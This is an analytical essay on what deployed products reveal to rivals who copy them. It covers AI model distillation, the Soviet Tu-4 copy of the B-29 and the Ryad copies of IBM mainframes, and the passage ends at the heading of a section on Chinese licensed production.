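# Reverse engineering of deployed technology, from the Tu-4 bomber to AI model distillation

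## What a product reveals about how it was made

Reverse engineering means finding out how a thing works, or how it was made, by examining the thing itself. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, define it as "extracting know-how or knowledge from a human-made artifact", and note that American law has generally allowed it for manufactured goods obtained honestly, for instance by buying them on the open market. Soviet engineers reverse engineered the American B-29 bomber to build the Tu-4, and AI developers do something similar, in a looser sense, when they put questions to a competitor's system and train their own on the answers.

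Such cases raise the question of whether anyone can profit from a technology, or gain power by it, without teaching rivals how to match it. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic statement of this question in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He argued that the owner of valuable information cannot simply sell it, because without legal protection any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the monopoly. In his view, the owner can keep the monopoly only by using the information himself. Arrow doubted that this would be very profitable, since others might exploit the information better. He also thought that productive use was "bound to reveal it, at least in part".

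He did not say how large a part. He was writing about information itself, which a buyer can copy once he has it, whereas having a bomber is not enough to copy it. For a deployed artifact (a product, machine or service that people outside its maker can capture, buy, inspect or query), the answer depends on what kind of knowledge a rival can get out of it. A leak here means that access to the artifact made a rival more capable, or reduced its time or costs, compared with what it would have achieved without access. Departing staff and espionage also spread knowledge, but not through the product, so they are a separate subject.

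### What a copier needs to know

A bakery that buys a competitor's sourdough loaf can weigh it, slice it and send a piece to a laboratory to learn the loaf's size, the density of its crumb, the kind of flour and the amount of salt. This is design knowledge, which covers a product's parts, layout, materials and behaviour.

Process knowledge is knowledge of how the maker produces the product: recipes, tools, settings and yields. For the loaf, it includes how long the dough stood overnight, at what temperature, and when the baker let steam into the oven. The competitor can guess at some of this from the crust, but more than one schedule may give the same crumb, and the loaf holds no trace of how many batches failed. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, David Teece gives the example of catalysts, the substances that drive petrochemical reactions.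 A catalyst's most important properties come from its physical structure, but a customer who analyses that structure still cannot deduce how the supplier produced it.

Products differ in how much they reveal about how they were made. Samuelson and Scotchmer observe that much manufacturing know-how stays in the factory when goods are sold, whereas the products of information industries carry more of it with them. The relevant knowledge in a film or sound recording is entirely on the surface unless it is encrypted. A computer program sold in machine-readable form also contains the knowledge, but a copier must do difficult analysis to recover it.

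Even the bakery's written recipe would leave something out, because the baker judges by touch when the dough is ready and may be unable to explain how. Skill that people have but have not written down is called tacit knowledge. According to Teece, it is hard to transfer unless the people who have it can demonstrate it to others, while codified knowledge is easy to transfer and therefore more exposed to theft.

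The last requirement is the copier's own ability to learn from the product. A competitor with ovens, a live starter and trained bakers will learn a good deal from a loaf, while a shoe shop would learn little. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, which a firm builds up as a by-product of its own research and manufacturing. Brief exposure does not create it, and a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter later. Much of their case rests on psychological research into how individuals learn, which they extend to firms while cautioning that a firm's capacity is more than the sum of its employees'. For rivals in the broad sense, which may include states, the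 term has to cover factories, data and computing power as well as skill.

### How a physical product reaches a rival

A rival that captures a product may have only one specimen, possibly damaged, with no manual or spare parts, and an engineer who cuts it open cannot test it afterwards. Engineers can learn about the design from the specimen, and specialists may also be able to infer parts of the manufacturing process from tool marks, welds and alloys.

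A buyer can learn more, because having several specimens allows both testing and dismantling, and ordinary customers get instructions and repairs. But the seller can limit what the buyer learns. It can encase components so that opening them breaks them, or ban disassembly in the contract, and a seller of weapons can offer foreigners a weaker version than its own forces use.

Licensed production reveals much more than the product alone, because the owner has to supply enough process knowledge for another firm to make it. The owner usually provides drawings and tooling, and often instructors, who can pass on tacit knowledge that drawings don't contain. The owner may still withhold a vital piece. In Teece's petrochemical example, the licensee runs its own plant but keeps buying the catalyst from the licensor, who can cut off the supply if the licensee breaks the contract. Samuelson and Scotchmer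 point out that an innovator may become more willing to license when it sees another firm making progress in reverse engineering its product without permission.

Obtaining and understanding a product is only part of copying it. Samuelson and Scotchmer describe four stages. The copier must notice that the product is worth copying; take it apart and analyse it; build prototypes and retool factories to turn the findings into a working product of its own; and bring that product to market. Engineers in the third stage can end up back in the second when they find that they have missed some know-how. A copier generally spends less than the innovator did, since it can skip the approaches that failed. Samuelson and Scotchmer judge that in manufacturing, the remaining cost and delay have usually been enough for the innovator to recover its investment.

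### What an AI model exposes

AI models reach rivals in two further ways, which require some background. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its developer creates it by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model's outputs come closer to a set of examples or score better on a set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

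Developers can keep a model's weights private, give some users limited access, or publish them for download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, explains that publication lets others reuse, modify and adapt the model. The developer cannot recall the file afterwards. Published weights do not include the training data or the methods that produced them, so much of the process knowledge stays with the developer. This hardly matters to a rival that only wants to use the model, since it can copy the weights at almost no cost, but it matters if the rival wants to build a better model than the one it downloaded.

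Query access exposes far less. The customer's software sends text over an API (a programming interface) to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. The customer usually pays by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and never receives the weights. A rival can observe only the model's behaviour, one answer at a time. The rival might try to compute some or all of the weights from those answers, which is called parameter extraction. More often it wants only the behaviour and can use distillation.

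Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, describes distillation as training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student learns to replicate the teacher's capabilities. Developers do this openly with their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum uses "adversarial" for distillation by outsiders, which is often covert and against the developer's terms. Unlike most products that engineers have taken apart, an AI model produces answers that can be used directly to train a competitor. The reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer, is especially useful for this, and developers usually hide the full version from customers.

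### The argument that a monopoly must leak

Together these points suggest an argument about anyone who holds a monopoly in AI:

1. A monopolist gains from AI only by using it or selling it.
2. Use or sale exposes outputs.
3. Exposed outputs let rivals reproduce the capability.
4. So the monopoly leaks.

The opening premise, that technology must be used or sold to bring profit or power, is close to a truism. Teece makes the commercial point that know-how "must be sold or used in the market" to generate profits, and an idle system brings no power either. But use and sale don't expose a system equally. A developer that sells access gives outsiders its outputs. An organisation that runs the system only internally, with no query access for outsiders, can keep the outputs private and reveal only what it makes with them. If the outputs stay private, a rival has none to train on.

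*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of AI markets, considers an intermediate arrangement in which a provider reserves its best model for selected partners. The provider's extra gains last as long as it withholds that model, and ordinary competition over the lesser one does not erode them. A rival who trained an equally good model unaided would presumably erode them quickly. The paper also notes that such programmes tend to move towards general availability. Even a monopolist that keeps its system secret reveals that such a system is possible if its results are good enough to notice. Samuelson and Scotchmer cite historical examples of technologies that others reinvented rapidly once they knew this.

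Rivals may be unable to reproduce a model's capability from its outputs because the outputs teach too little. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper on how investors responded to two Chinese AI models, gives two reasons. Providers can show a model's conclusions but withhold or summarise the reasoning behind them. Also, the student model trains on situations the teacher gets into, but in service its own mistakes lead it into other situations, where it has no example from the teacher to follow. It may therefore approach the teacher's scores on standard tests without acquiring the teacher's ability to recover from an error. This second reason is weaker against a persistent rival. One method in the Frontier Model Forum's briefing is to send the teacher a candidate chain of reasoning and ask for criticism and improvements. A rival could send its own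 student's failed attempts and so get help in those situations. How much it gains would depend on how many such queries it can afford and how many the provider allows.

Even when the outputs are informative enough, a rival may lack the resources to use them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the student's capability depends in part on how many outputs the rival collects and how much computing power it has for training. It also depends on the rival's engineers and the model they start from. Because rivals differ in this absorptive capacity, the same API may reveal a great deal to one customer and nothing to another.

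### Shortening a lag and ending a lead

The conclusion that "the monopoly leaks" can mean two things with very different consequences. A leak may shorten the lag, which is the time between the leader first having a capability and a rival matching it, but leave the leader ahead. Or it may end the lead, which happens only if the rival matches the leader's current best.

Suppose a leader produces a markedly better model every four months and sells access to it immediately, while a rival needs eighteen months to match each model unaided but six months with query access. Query access saves the rival a year, but the rival is still behind because the leader's next model comes out two months before the copy is ready. If the leader produced a new model only once a year, the same rival would draw level for the second half of every year. A rival that only copies can't start until the model is released,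 so its lag is at least the time the leader keeps the model in-house, which the leader controls completely, plus the time copying takes.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, build a similar limit into an economic model of an incumbent and a distilling competitor. A competitor that trains on *n* tokens of the incumbent's output gets a model of quality

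q = q_max − k / nᵗ

where *k* measures how inefficient the training is and *t*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast quality improves with more tokens. Returns diminish steeply. To halve the remaining distance to the ceiling q_max, the competitor needs 2^(1/t) times as many tokens, which is four times as many if *t* is one half and about a thousand times as many if *t* is one tenth. The ceiling itself lies below the incumbent's quality, so in this model distillation never ends the lead.

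But that is an assumption, which the three economists justify by saying that distillation cannot create information beyond what the incumbent's model already encodes. They apply it to a competitor that learns solely from that model. It doesn't cover a rival that also has its own data and research, or one that learns from several teacher models with different strengths. A shorter lag might let such a rival end the incumbent's lead, if it spends the time and money it saved on original work.

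A measured lag does not show how much has leaked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models (those with published weights) only several months behind the best proprietary ones. That gap would look the same whether the followers copied or worked things out for themselves. Attributing any of it to a leak requires estimating how long the followers would have taken without access.

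A firm may still make a good profit after a leak shortens its lead over imitators. *The Logic of Appropriability* (Winter, 2006) expresses the innovator's return as (P − c)Δt, the price less the cost of production, multiplied by the time before imitators arrive. Suppose a model cost $300 million to develop and earns $20 million a month until a rival matches it, and nothing after that. With a lag of twenty-four months, the developer makes a profit of $180 million. A leak that cuts the lag to eighteen months removes two thirds of that profit, and a cut to twelve months produces a loss of $60 million. Whether the leak matters commercially therefore depends on how the shortened lag compares with the fifteen months the developer needs to break even.

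No one can calculate such a break-even point for power in advance. A government that needs ten years to rebuild its forces around a new capability gains little from being six months ahead, but a developer that can use those six months to build its next model may keep its lead even if a rival copies every model it sells.

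## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The Tupolev Tu-4 was a Soviet heavy bomber of the late 1940s and a close copy of the American B-29 Superfortress. Soviet engineers worked from B-29s that had landed in their country during the Second World War. The case is nearly a pure test of what captured aircraft reveal, except that the engineers also had manuals found on board and may have had other documents. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, a history that draws largely on the writings of Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist on the project, reports that Soviet intelligence had already collected manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29. *Tu-4 BULL*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists a defector's claim that the Soviet Union had partial blueprints by 1943.

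### How the bombers reached Moscow

By the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 operational aircraft but, by one estimate, only 32 serviceable four-engine bombers. Stalin had tried three times to get B-29s through Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying allies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) mentions a request for 120. The United States sent medium bombers, fighters and transports but refused to send heavy bombers.

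On 29 July 1944, an American crew returning from a raid on Manchuria landed its B-29 at Vladivostok with electrical trouble. Two more crews landed in November, and a fourth B-29 crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The airmen eventually went home through Iran. The US government, which wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, made no concerted effort to recover the bombers.

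Soviet naval pilots relabelled the switches with the help of an English dictionary and began test flights in January 1945. On 22 June, Stalin launched a programme to build an exact copy within two years. He cancelled Samolet 64, a bomber that Andrei Tupolev was already designing, and put Tupolev in charge of the copy. Tupolev thought his own design could surpass the B-29 in range and payload. FAS gives Samolet 64 a planned range of 6,500 km with a 4,000 kg load, compared with the 5,400 km with 3,000 kg that the Tu-4 later achieved. But Samolet 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment.

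Tupolev had three flyable aircraft, so he avoided the usual choice between testing a specimen and taking it apart. His team dismantled one, kept another on the ground for reference and gave the third to the test pilots. They also took parts from the wreck.

### Measuring and assigning the parts

Engineers removed each component, measured, weighed and photographed it, identified its material and handed it to a design team for reproduction. Tupolev could call on some 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. According to Smithsonian magazine, the bomber had 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a 2001 report on the same research, has the same figures for parts and drawings. Some accounts put the number of drawings at 105,000, probably by confusing it with the number of parts.

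Stalin forbade changes because altering one part would force alterations to its neighbours. His rule also made the B-29 a common specification, so hundreds of factories could make parts that had to fit together without waiting for one another's design decisions. Senior officials answered for missed deadlines to Lavrenti Beria, the feared overseer of state security. Tupolev's team even copied a repair patch in the fuselage, which Kerber explained as a precaution against being accused of disobeying Stalin.

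### Aluminium sheet, new materials and remote-controlled guns

Soviet engineers could not copy the aircraft's skin exactly. Its standard thickness on the B-29 was 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 mm, which Soviet mills could not produce because they worked in metric sizes. Using 1.8 mm sheet throughout would have made that skin about 13 percent heavier and shortened the bomber's range, while thinner sheet throughout would have weakened the structure. The engineers instead analysed how strong each part needed to be and chose thicknesses between 0.8 and 1.8 mm. They could measure the sheet on a complete aircraft, but they had to calculate the loads it carried, so copying the bomber required engineers who could do that analysis.

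Once laboratories had determined what a part was made of, Soviet factories had to change their standard techniques to produce the material themselves. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially challenging, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The defensive guns seemed even further beyond Soviet reach. Because the B-29's crew compartments were pressurised, Boeing could not cut large openings in them for guns. The gunners sat behind transparent blisters and aimed sights electrically linked to turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. General Electric analogue computers aimed and fired the weapons. A gunner could take control of any turret he was in a position to aim. The system contained many intricate parts and switches that were new to Soviet industry, yet a team under I. I. Toropov reproduced it, to Tupolev's amazement.

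Soviet engineers then replaced the American .50-calibre machine guns with their own 23 mm cannon. A cannon shell follows a different path from a machine-gun bullet, so the engineers presumably had to understand the computers' ballistic calculations well enough to change them.

### Where Soviet engineers departed from the original

The B-29 had Wright R-3350 engines of 2,200 horsepower. Tupolev let the engine designer Arkadiy Shvetsov use his own ASh-73TK instead, rated at 2,300 horsepower. It was also partly derived from American designs. Soviet factories had been building a Wright engine under licence since the late 1930s, and the cylinders of the Tu-4's engines were similar to those of the licensed model, according to *An American in Moscow*, an essay from the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium. Shvetsov also kept the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. He could combine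 these with his own engine because his industry had spent years learning from earlier Wright designs.

Others on the project had also built up absorptive capacity before the B-29s arrived. Dmitry Markov, who ran the daily work, had helped adapt an American Vultee aircraft for Soviet use. The air regiment that received the flying B-29 in July 1945 already operated 31 American bombers, 19 B-25s and 12 B-17s.

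CBS News reports that Soviet engineers copied some of the B-29's flaws, and quotes a Tupolev historian who recalls that the Soviet engines caught fire just as the American ones did. But the fires are poor evidence of blind copying, because the Tu-4 used a Soviet engine designed by Shvetsov rather than a copy of the American one. Both countries had rushed a new and very powerful engine into service, which may be enough to explain the fires.

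Soviet factories could not make tyres in the size that the B-29 needed, so agents went to the West and bought them on the war surplus market.

### How close the copy came, and how late

The Tu-4 weighed only about one percent more than the B-29. It first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order, and three appeared at a Moscow air show that August. Western observers thought they were the interned B-29s until a passenger version, the Tu-70, followed them. The Tu-70 contained parts from the dismantled American aircraft.

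The Tu-4's early Shvetsov engines overheated and performed worse than the B-29's Wright engines, despite their higher rated power. The propellers, de-icing systems and landing gear also had problems at first. On 18 October 1951, a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. Factories built 847 Tu-4s before production ended in 1952.

The Tu-4 first flew four years and eight months after the B-29, which had flown in September 1942. The lag in use was slightly longer. The B-29 entered combat in June 1944, and the Tu-4 became fully operational five years later, in mid-1949, according to Ingenium.

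It is uncertain how much longer the Soviet Union would have taken to build such a bomber without the captured aircraft, because Stalin cancelled Samolet 64, the project that might have shown this. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that without the Tu-4 the country could not have delivered its nuclear weapons "for many years". That is plausible, since any Soviet design would have needed radar and navigation equipment that Soviet industry did not yet make. But if Stalin had given Samolet 64 the same priority, it would have had some of the same people and factories.

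The United States stayed ahead in bombers despite the copy. By 1949 the US Air Force had the B-50, an improved B-29, and the much larger B-36, and Boeing had flown the jet-powered B-47. The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission. American B-29 losses in the Korean War reinforced the Soviet view that the Tu-4 was obsolete, and jet bombers began to replace it in 1954. But the Tu-4 had given the Soviet Union a way to carry atomic bombs. It was also one reason the United States and Canada spent enormous sums on radar chains, interceptors and missiles to defend against it and the jets they expected to follow.

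### Whether the project modernised Soviet industry

Some historians think the aircraft mattered less than what Soviet industry learned by building it. Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that the Tu-4 brought the entire Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts supplier, into the modern age. Smithsonian magazine more cautiously describes the project as a path to rapid modernisation but adds that Soviet technology remained inferior. Both cite new materials and manufacturing methods, and Tupolev's way of coordinating suppliers, which the Soviet space programme later adopted. The Kazan factory that built the first Tu-4s had to install new machine tools and jigs and teach thousands of workers new skills.

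Soviet industry was learning from several foreign technologies at once. *Серийное самолетостроение. 1946-1964* ("Series Aircraft Production, 1946–1964"), part of a Russian history of the aviation industry, describes how two engine factories began copying captured German jet engines in 1945 and built more than a hundred within a year.

According to the same history, *Серийное самолетостроение. 1946-1964*, factories had to master pressurised cabins and high-precision flush riveting to build the MiG-15 jet fighter, which went into production in 1948. The B-29 had both features, and the Tu-4 was already in production, so the fighter factories had not automatically gained whatever the bomber's builders had learned. The case for modernisation is convincing for the bomber plants and their suppliers, but this evidence does not support the claim about the entire industry.

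### The sale of the Rolls-Royce engines

The MiG-15's engine also came from a copy, but this time the Soviet Union had bought the originals. In 1947 it acquired ten Nene and ten Derwent jet engines from Rolls-Royce in Britain. They were twice as powerful as the German engines and used less fuel. Soviet copies of both passed acceptance tests on 30 and 31 December, and the aviation minister reported to Stalin that they fully matched the British engines' performance.

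By most accounts the hard part was the heat-resistant alloys, especially those in the turbine blades, which must keep their shape while spinning in very hot gas. An alloy's strength depends on both its composition and how the maker melts, forges and heat-treats it. The minister's figures covered thrust, fuel consumption and weight but not running hours, so they don't show whether the Soviet blades lasted as long as the British ones.

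The copied Nene, called the RD-45, produced 2,150 kg of thrust. Vladimir Klimov's designers raised this by about a quarter, to 2,700 kg, in the VK-1, and Soviet factories built some 50,000 of the improved engine. The Nene was a modern engine when Rolls-Royce sold it, and Soviet designers put its derivatives into a swept-wing fighter of their own, the MiG-15. The MiG-15 did well against B-29s over Korea and, in the Russian account, fought on equal terms with the Sabre, the newest American jet fighter. The engine purchase thus helped produce a weapon equal to the best American one of its time, which the copied bomber never was.

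### Why famous copies give no success rate

Historians' accounts of the Tu-4 show fairly well which parts were hard to copy. Tupolev needed every component, so when he could not copy one he had to find a substitute or another source, which left evidence in the finished aircraft. The accounts cover the tyres he bought and the engine he replaced, as well as the guns that Toropov reproduced.

A copied bomber that flies over Moscow in front of foreign attachés attracts historians for decades, but a government whose engineers fail to reproduce a captured machine may cancel the work without announcing that it ever began. Suppose that states made a hundred attempts to copy foreign weapons and succeeded in twenty, and that historians wrote about fifteen of the successes and two of the failures. A reader who knew all seventeen histories would put the success rate at 88 percent instead of 20. Reading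 more histories of the same kind would not correct the error. The reader would need a list of attempts compiled regardless of outcome, which is hard to obtain for secret military projects.

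## The Soviet copies of IBM mainframes

Some two decades after Tupolev's engineers copied the B-29 part by part, Soviet planners set out to copy the behaviour of IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes (large computers that served a whole organisation). They wanted computers that could run programs written for the System/360, even if the electronics inside were different. The copies were officially called the Unified System, or ES EVM from its Russian initials, but were better known as Ryad, Russian for "series". Soviet and East European factories built more than 15,000 of them before production ended in the 1990s.

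### Why Soviet planners chose IBM's design

IBM announced System/360, a family of computers, on 7 April 1964. The project cost more than $5 billion, according to *Simulating the IBM 360/50 mainframe from its microcode* (2022), an engineer's account of one model. A program written for a smaller machine would also run on the larger ones. A railway could track its wagons on a small computer in one yard and use the same program on a bigger computer in a busier yard, as Goodman (1979) explains in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 machines.

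Soviet engineers had designed their computers mainly for scientific calculation, with too little memory for keeping records. Users also altered their machines, so even computers of the same model often could not share programs, according to the declassified CIA assessment *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). The first Soviet attempt at a compatible family, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program and poorly suited to data processing. Goodman doubts that factories made more than a thousand of them.

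The CIA concluded that the planners adopted IBM's design to save time and resources. The design was already proven, and IBM and its customers had written a vast number of programs for it. East Germany, which was already working on a machine of this kind, pushed for the IBM design. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists wanted to develop a domestic line instead, such as the Minsk or the BESM, a series of large scientific computers.

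It is unclear when Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's mainframes. The official date is December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, around 1964. Serial production began in late 1972, three years after the official date and about eight years after the leak Holland reports.

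Some partners were less keen than others. Poland preferred its own Odra computers, and Czechoslovakia did not want to give up its own programme. The Hungarian model, the ES-1010, used a licensed French design that could not run IBM's programs, and the Czechoslovak ES-1021 had only part of IBM's instruction set. The other five of the seven planned models were copies of System/360.

### Copying the instructions and the programs

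*The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. A year later, Goodman wrote more precisely that no one had copied a major computer down to its components, and that the bloc had duplicated System/360 functionally, with the same instructions and data connections but different parts.

An instruction set is the list of basic operations a program can use, such as adding two numbers, with rules for how each treats its data. IBM had published its instruction set because programmers needed it, so the bloc's engineers could copy it from manuals. Ryad's instruction set was identical to IBM's, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980). The CIA also judged that IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the engineers more than studying IBM machines.

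The manuals define the result of each instruction but not how the circuits produce it. Most System/360 models used microcode, a stored sequence of elementary steps for each instruction, which IBM had written for its own circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so IBM's microcode was practically useless on them and Soviet engineers had to write their own. The designers of the ES-1020, the first Soviet model, may have tried to use IBM's microcode directly, and the CIA suspected that this caused the failures of the first machines.

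IBM's programs were also easy to obtain. Some bloc countries had legally bought System/360 computers, which came with software and the right to join SHARE, IBM's main user group. Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of man-years on this software. Ryad's two operating systems (the programs that manage a computer's memory and devices) had all the major features of IBM's. Their commands were still in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary.

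But adapting the operating systems took the bloc about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The engineers found many small incompatibilities between Ryad and IBM hardware. They also had little experience testing large programs, and young programmers found the work tedious. Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on the ES-1020 failed, but an unmodified IBM operating system ran application programs without trouble on East Germany's ES-1040, which matched IBM's hardware more closely.

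### Rebuilding the hardware

Soviet factories could not learn to make the parts from manuals. Ryad needed integrated circuits, which Soviet industry modelled on American chips and could make only in small quantities before 1973. Many were defective, and the military had first choice of the better ones. Workers wired panels by hand and tested assemblies with voltmeters and oscilloscopes, while most Western manufacturers used computerised test equipment.

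Manufacturing problems also limited the memory, which stored data in magnetic rings. The designers had specified rings 0.6 mm across, but the factories used 0.8 mm rings, which needed more power and gave off more heat. Most Ryads had either Bulgarian disk drives that held 7.25 megabytes or imported ones that held 30. Bulgaria bought many of the recording heads for its drives in the West.

Western publications sometimes misled the engineers. For the ES-1050, a large Soviet model, they used twelve-layer circuit boards, whereas American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar components. The CIA thought articles praising multilayer boards had probably influenced the Soviet designers. The designers may not have noticed that American enthusiasm had since faded because every extra layer made a board harder to manufacture without defects.

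East Germany did best. It dismantled and measured IBM equipment, and needed at least 7,000 man-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes. In 1977 the CIA believed the East Germans had tried to copy the physical layout and components as well. It revised this assessment in 1980 because a circuit board analysts had examined did not seem to be a copy of any Western board. Perhaps the East Germans learned from the dismantled equipment and then designed their own. In either case, they had strong absorptive capacity, with experience in high-quality fabrication and close contact with West German manufacturers.

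### How late the machines were

The table dates every IBM model to 1965, the year of IBM's first deliveries according to the reference page *IBM System/360*. The CIA compared Ryad's speed and memory with the designers' targets, shown in brackets. The IBM counterparts are approximate, especially for the two smallest machines.

| Ryad model | Nearest IBM model | IBM date | Bloc date | Lag | Thousand operations per second | Memory, thousand characters | Reliability |
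|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 (USSR, Bulgaria) | 360/30 | 1965 | Late 1972 | 7 years | 15–17 (20) | 64 (256) | Poor |
| ES-1030 (USSR) | 360/40 | 1965 | Late 1972 | 7 years | 60–70 (100) | 128 (512) | Poor |
| ES-1040 (East Germany) | 360/50 | 1965 | By early 1974 | 8–9 years | 250–300 (380) | 256 (1,024) | High |
| ES-1050 (USSR) | 360/65 | 1965 | A few delivered by 1977 | About 12 years | About 500 (target not given) | 1,024 (target not given) | Some barely worked |

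The ES-1040 was somewhat faster than the 360/50 but missed its target speed. The processors in the Soviet ES-1020 and ES-1030 worked satisfactorily by 1977, but users complained of overheating and of frequent breakdowns in disk drives and other attached equipment. Faster versions, the ES-1022 and ES-1033, went into production in 1976, and some dissatisfied owners sent their ES-1020s back to the factory for conversion.

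The bloc built about 1,700 Ryads from 1971 to 1975, of which the Soviet Union made some 1,370. Moscow never published a production target, but the CIA inferred one of 12,000 to 15,000 from a planning official's hint. If that estimate is right, the factories delivered only 10 to 15 percent of the plan. Goodman suggests they may have delivered about a third.

By then IBM had moved on to its next family, System/370, which appeared in 1970 and 1971. The bloc tested its first prototypes of an equivalent, Ryad II, in 1976 and was shipping Soviet models in late 1979. The bloc's lag behind IBM had grown from about seven years to eight or nine, and the Soviet models still lacked virtual memory, System/370's most distinctive feature, which lets programs use disk storage as if it were main memory.

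### Whether copying kept the bloc behind

Critics of the decision argue that it tied Soviet computing to a design that IBM kept changing. Virtual memory is their best example. The CIA thought that Soviet or East German engineers could have added it to the first Ryads in their own way, but then the machines could not have run IBM's operating systems. IBM was also moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which was harder for outsiders to obtain. In 1980 the CIA predicted that the lag would grow, and that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

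The Soviet Union was already behind when it built its own designs. Goodman considers IBM's 1400 series, which sold in quantity from 1960 and 1961, the true counterpart of the Ural-10 of 1965, which implies a lag of four or five years. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) described a "troubled and lagging" industry before serial production of Ryad began. The lag grew after the switch to copying, though it might have grown anyway as American factories pulled ahead in microelectronics. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) saw little prospect of catching up, and the causes it listed included some unrelated to copying IBM, such as a late start in computer-aided design and officials' fear that computers could help opponents of the regime.

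Other companies copied System/360 without such delays. The American firm RCA had a compatible machine, built with integrated circuits, by late 1965, less than two years after IBM's announcement. Goodman judged that Japanese firms later became the most successful copiers. Copying does not in itself cause a seven-year lag. RCA had access to the same published instruction set as the Soviet engineers, but it could also draw on an advanced electronics industry and didn't need six governments to agree. If the official date of the Soviet decision is right, more than half of Ryad's delay came before the joint programme began.

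Critics also complain that Ryad starved domestic lines, and it did replace some of them. The Minsk plant stopped making its Minsk-32 by the end of 1975 to concentrate on Ryad, and the Kazan plant moved resources from another Soviet model to the ES-1030. But Ryad accounted for only 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. Excluding Ryad, the CIA's total for the value of production rose from about 900 million roubles in 1971 to about 2.4 billion in 1975. Some of these other computers were also modelled on American machines, so the figures don't show that original design prospered.

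The BESM-6, whose supposed loss critics most often regret, also survived. Goodman counts just over 150 built by 1977. Production continued until 1987 and reached a total of about 355, so more than half were built after Ryad was well established. Even the BESM-6 had many features of the British Atlas computer, and its successor, the El'brus-1, seems to have followed an American model. The production figures don't show whether Ryad took talented designers away from better projects, but it probably took some, because 70 to 80 research and production organisations worked on it.

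Defenders of the decision point to the software library and common standards that came with IBM's design. The standards did help. Disk drives and printers that could handle Cyrillic text became generally available for the first time, and publishers printed 50,000 to 100,000 copies of books on the new system, when 10,000 had been a large printing for a programming text. Programmers trained at one installation could also use much of what they had learned at another.

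IBM's software library was less useful to the Soviets than its size suggested. In 1977 the CIA found that most programs on Ryads were rewritten Minsk-32 programs. Many IBM programs needed more memory or disk space than Ryads had, and others suited American businesses but not Soviet ministries. Poor service reduced the benefit further. An agricultural research institute in Uzbekistan kept its ES-1020 in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated, and used its computer equipment for three hours a day instead of the required fifteen.

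### The machines that no one built

No one can know what Soviet engineers would have built if planners had spent Ryad's resources on a domestic computer family. The Ural-10 is weak evidence that they would have failed, because it never had such resources. Goodman himself sees the contrast between Ural and Ryad hardware as a sign of what the Soviet system could do once its leaders made something a priority. Some of the improvement that defenders attribute to copying IBM may therefore have come from money and political attention.

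A Soviet-designed family of computers would have needed chips, memory and disk drives from the same factories as Ryad, so it would probably have had many of the same breakdowns and shortages. Its designers could have built the machines around the parts they had and added virtual memory when they were ready. But users would have had to write their own versions of programs that Ryad's owners could at least try to borrow.

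Poland had instead built its Odra computers under a British licence. The CIA described the line as successful and reported that the Poles preferred it to Ryad. But as the Soviets pressed Poland harder to join the Ryad programme, Poland's chances of selling Odras to the rest of the bloc shrank.

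## Licensed production: Chinese fighters and high-speed trains

A licence, like the one behind Poland's Odra computers, gives the buyer manufacturing knowledge that a captured specimen does not contain. Besides drawings, tooling and training, the licensor often supplies kits of parts for the buyer to assemble while it learns to make the parts itself. China made two very large purchases of this kind, for Russia's Su-27 fighter in the mid-1990s and for foreign high-speed trains from 2004.

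### Earlier licences from the Soviet Union

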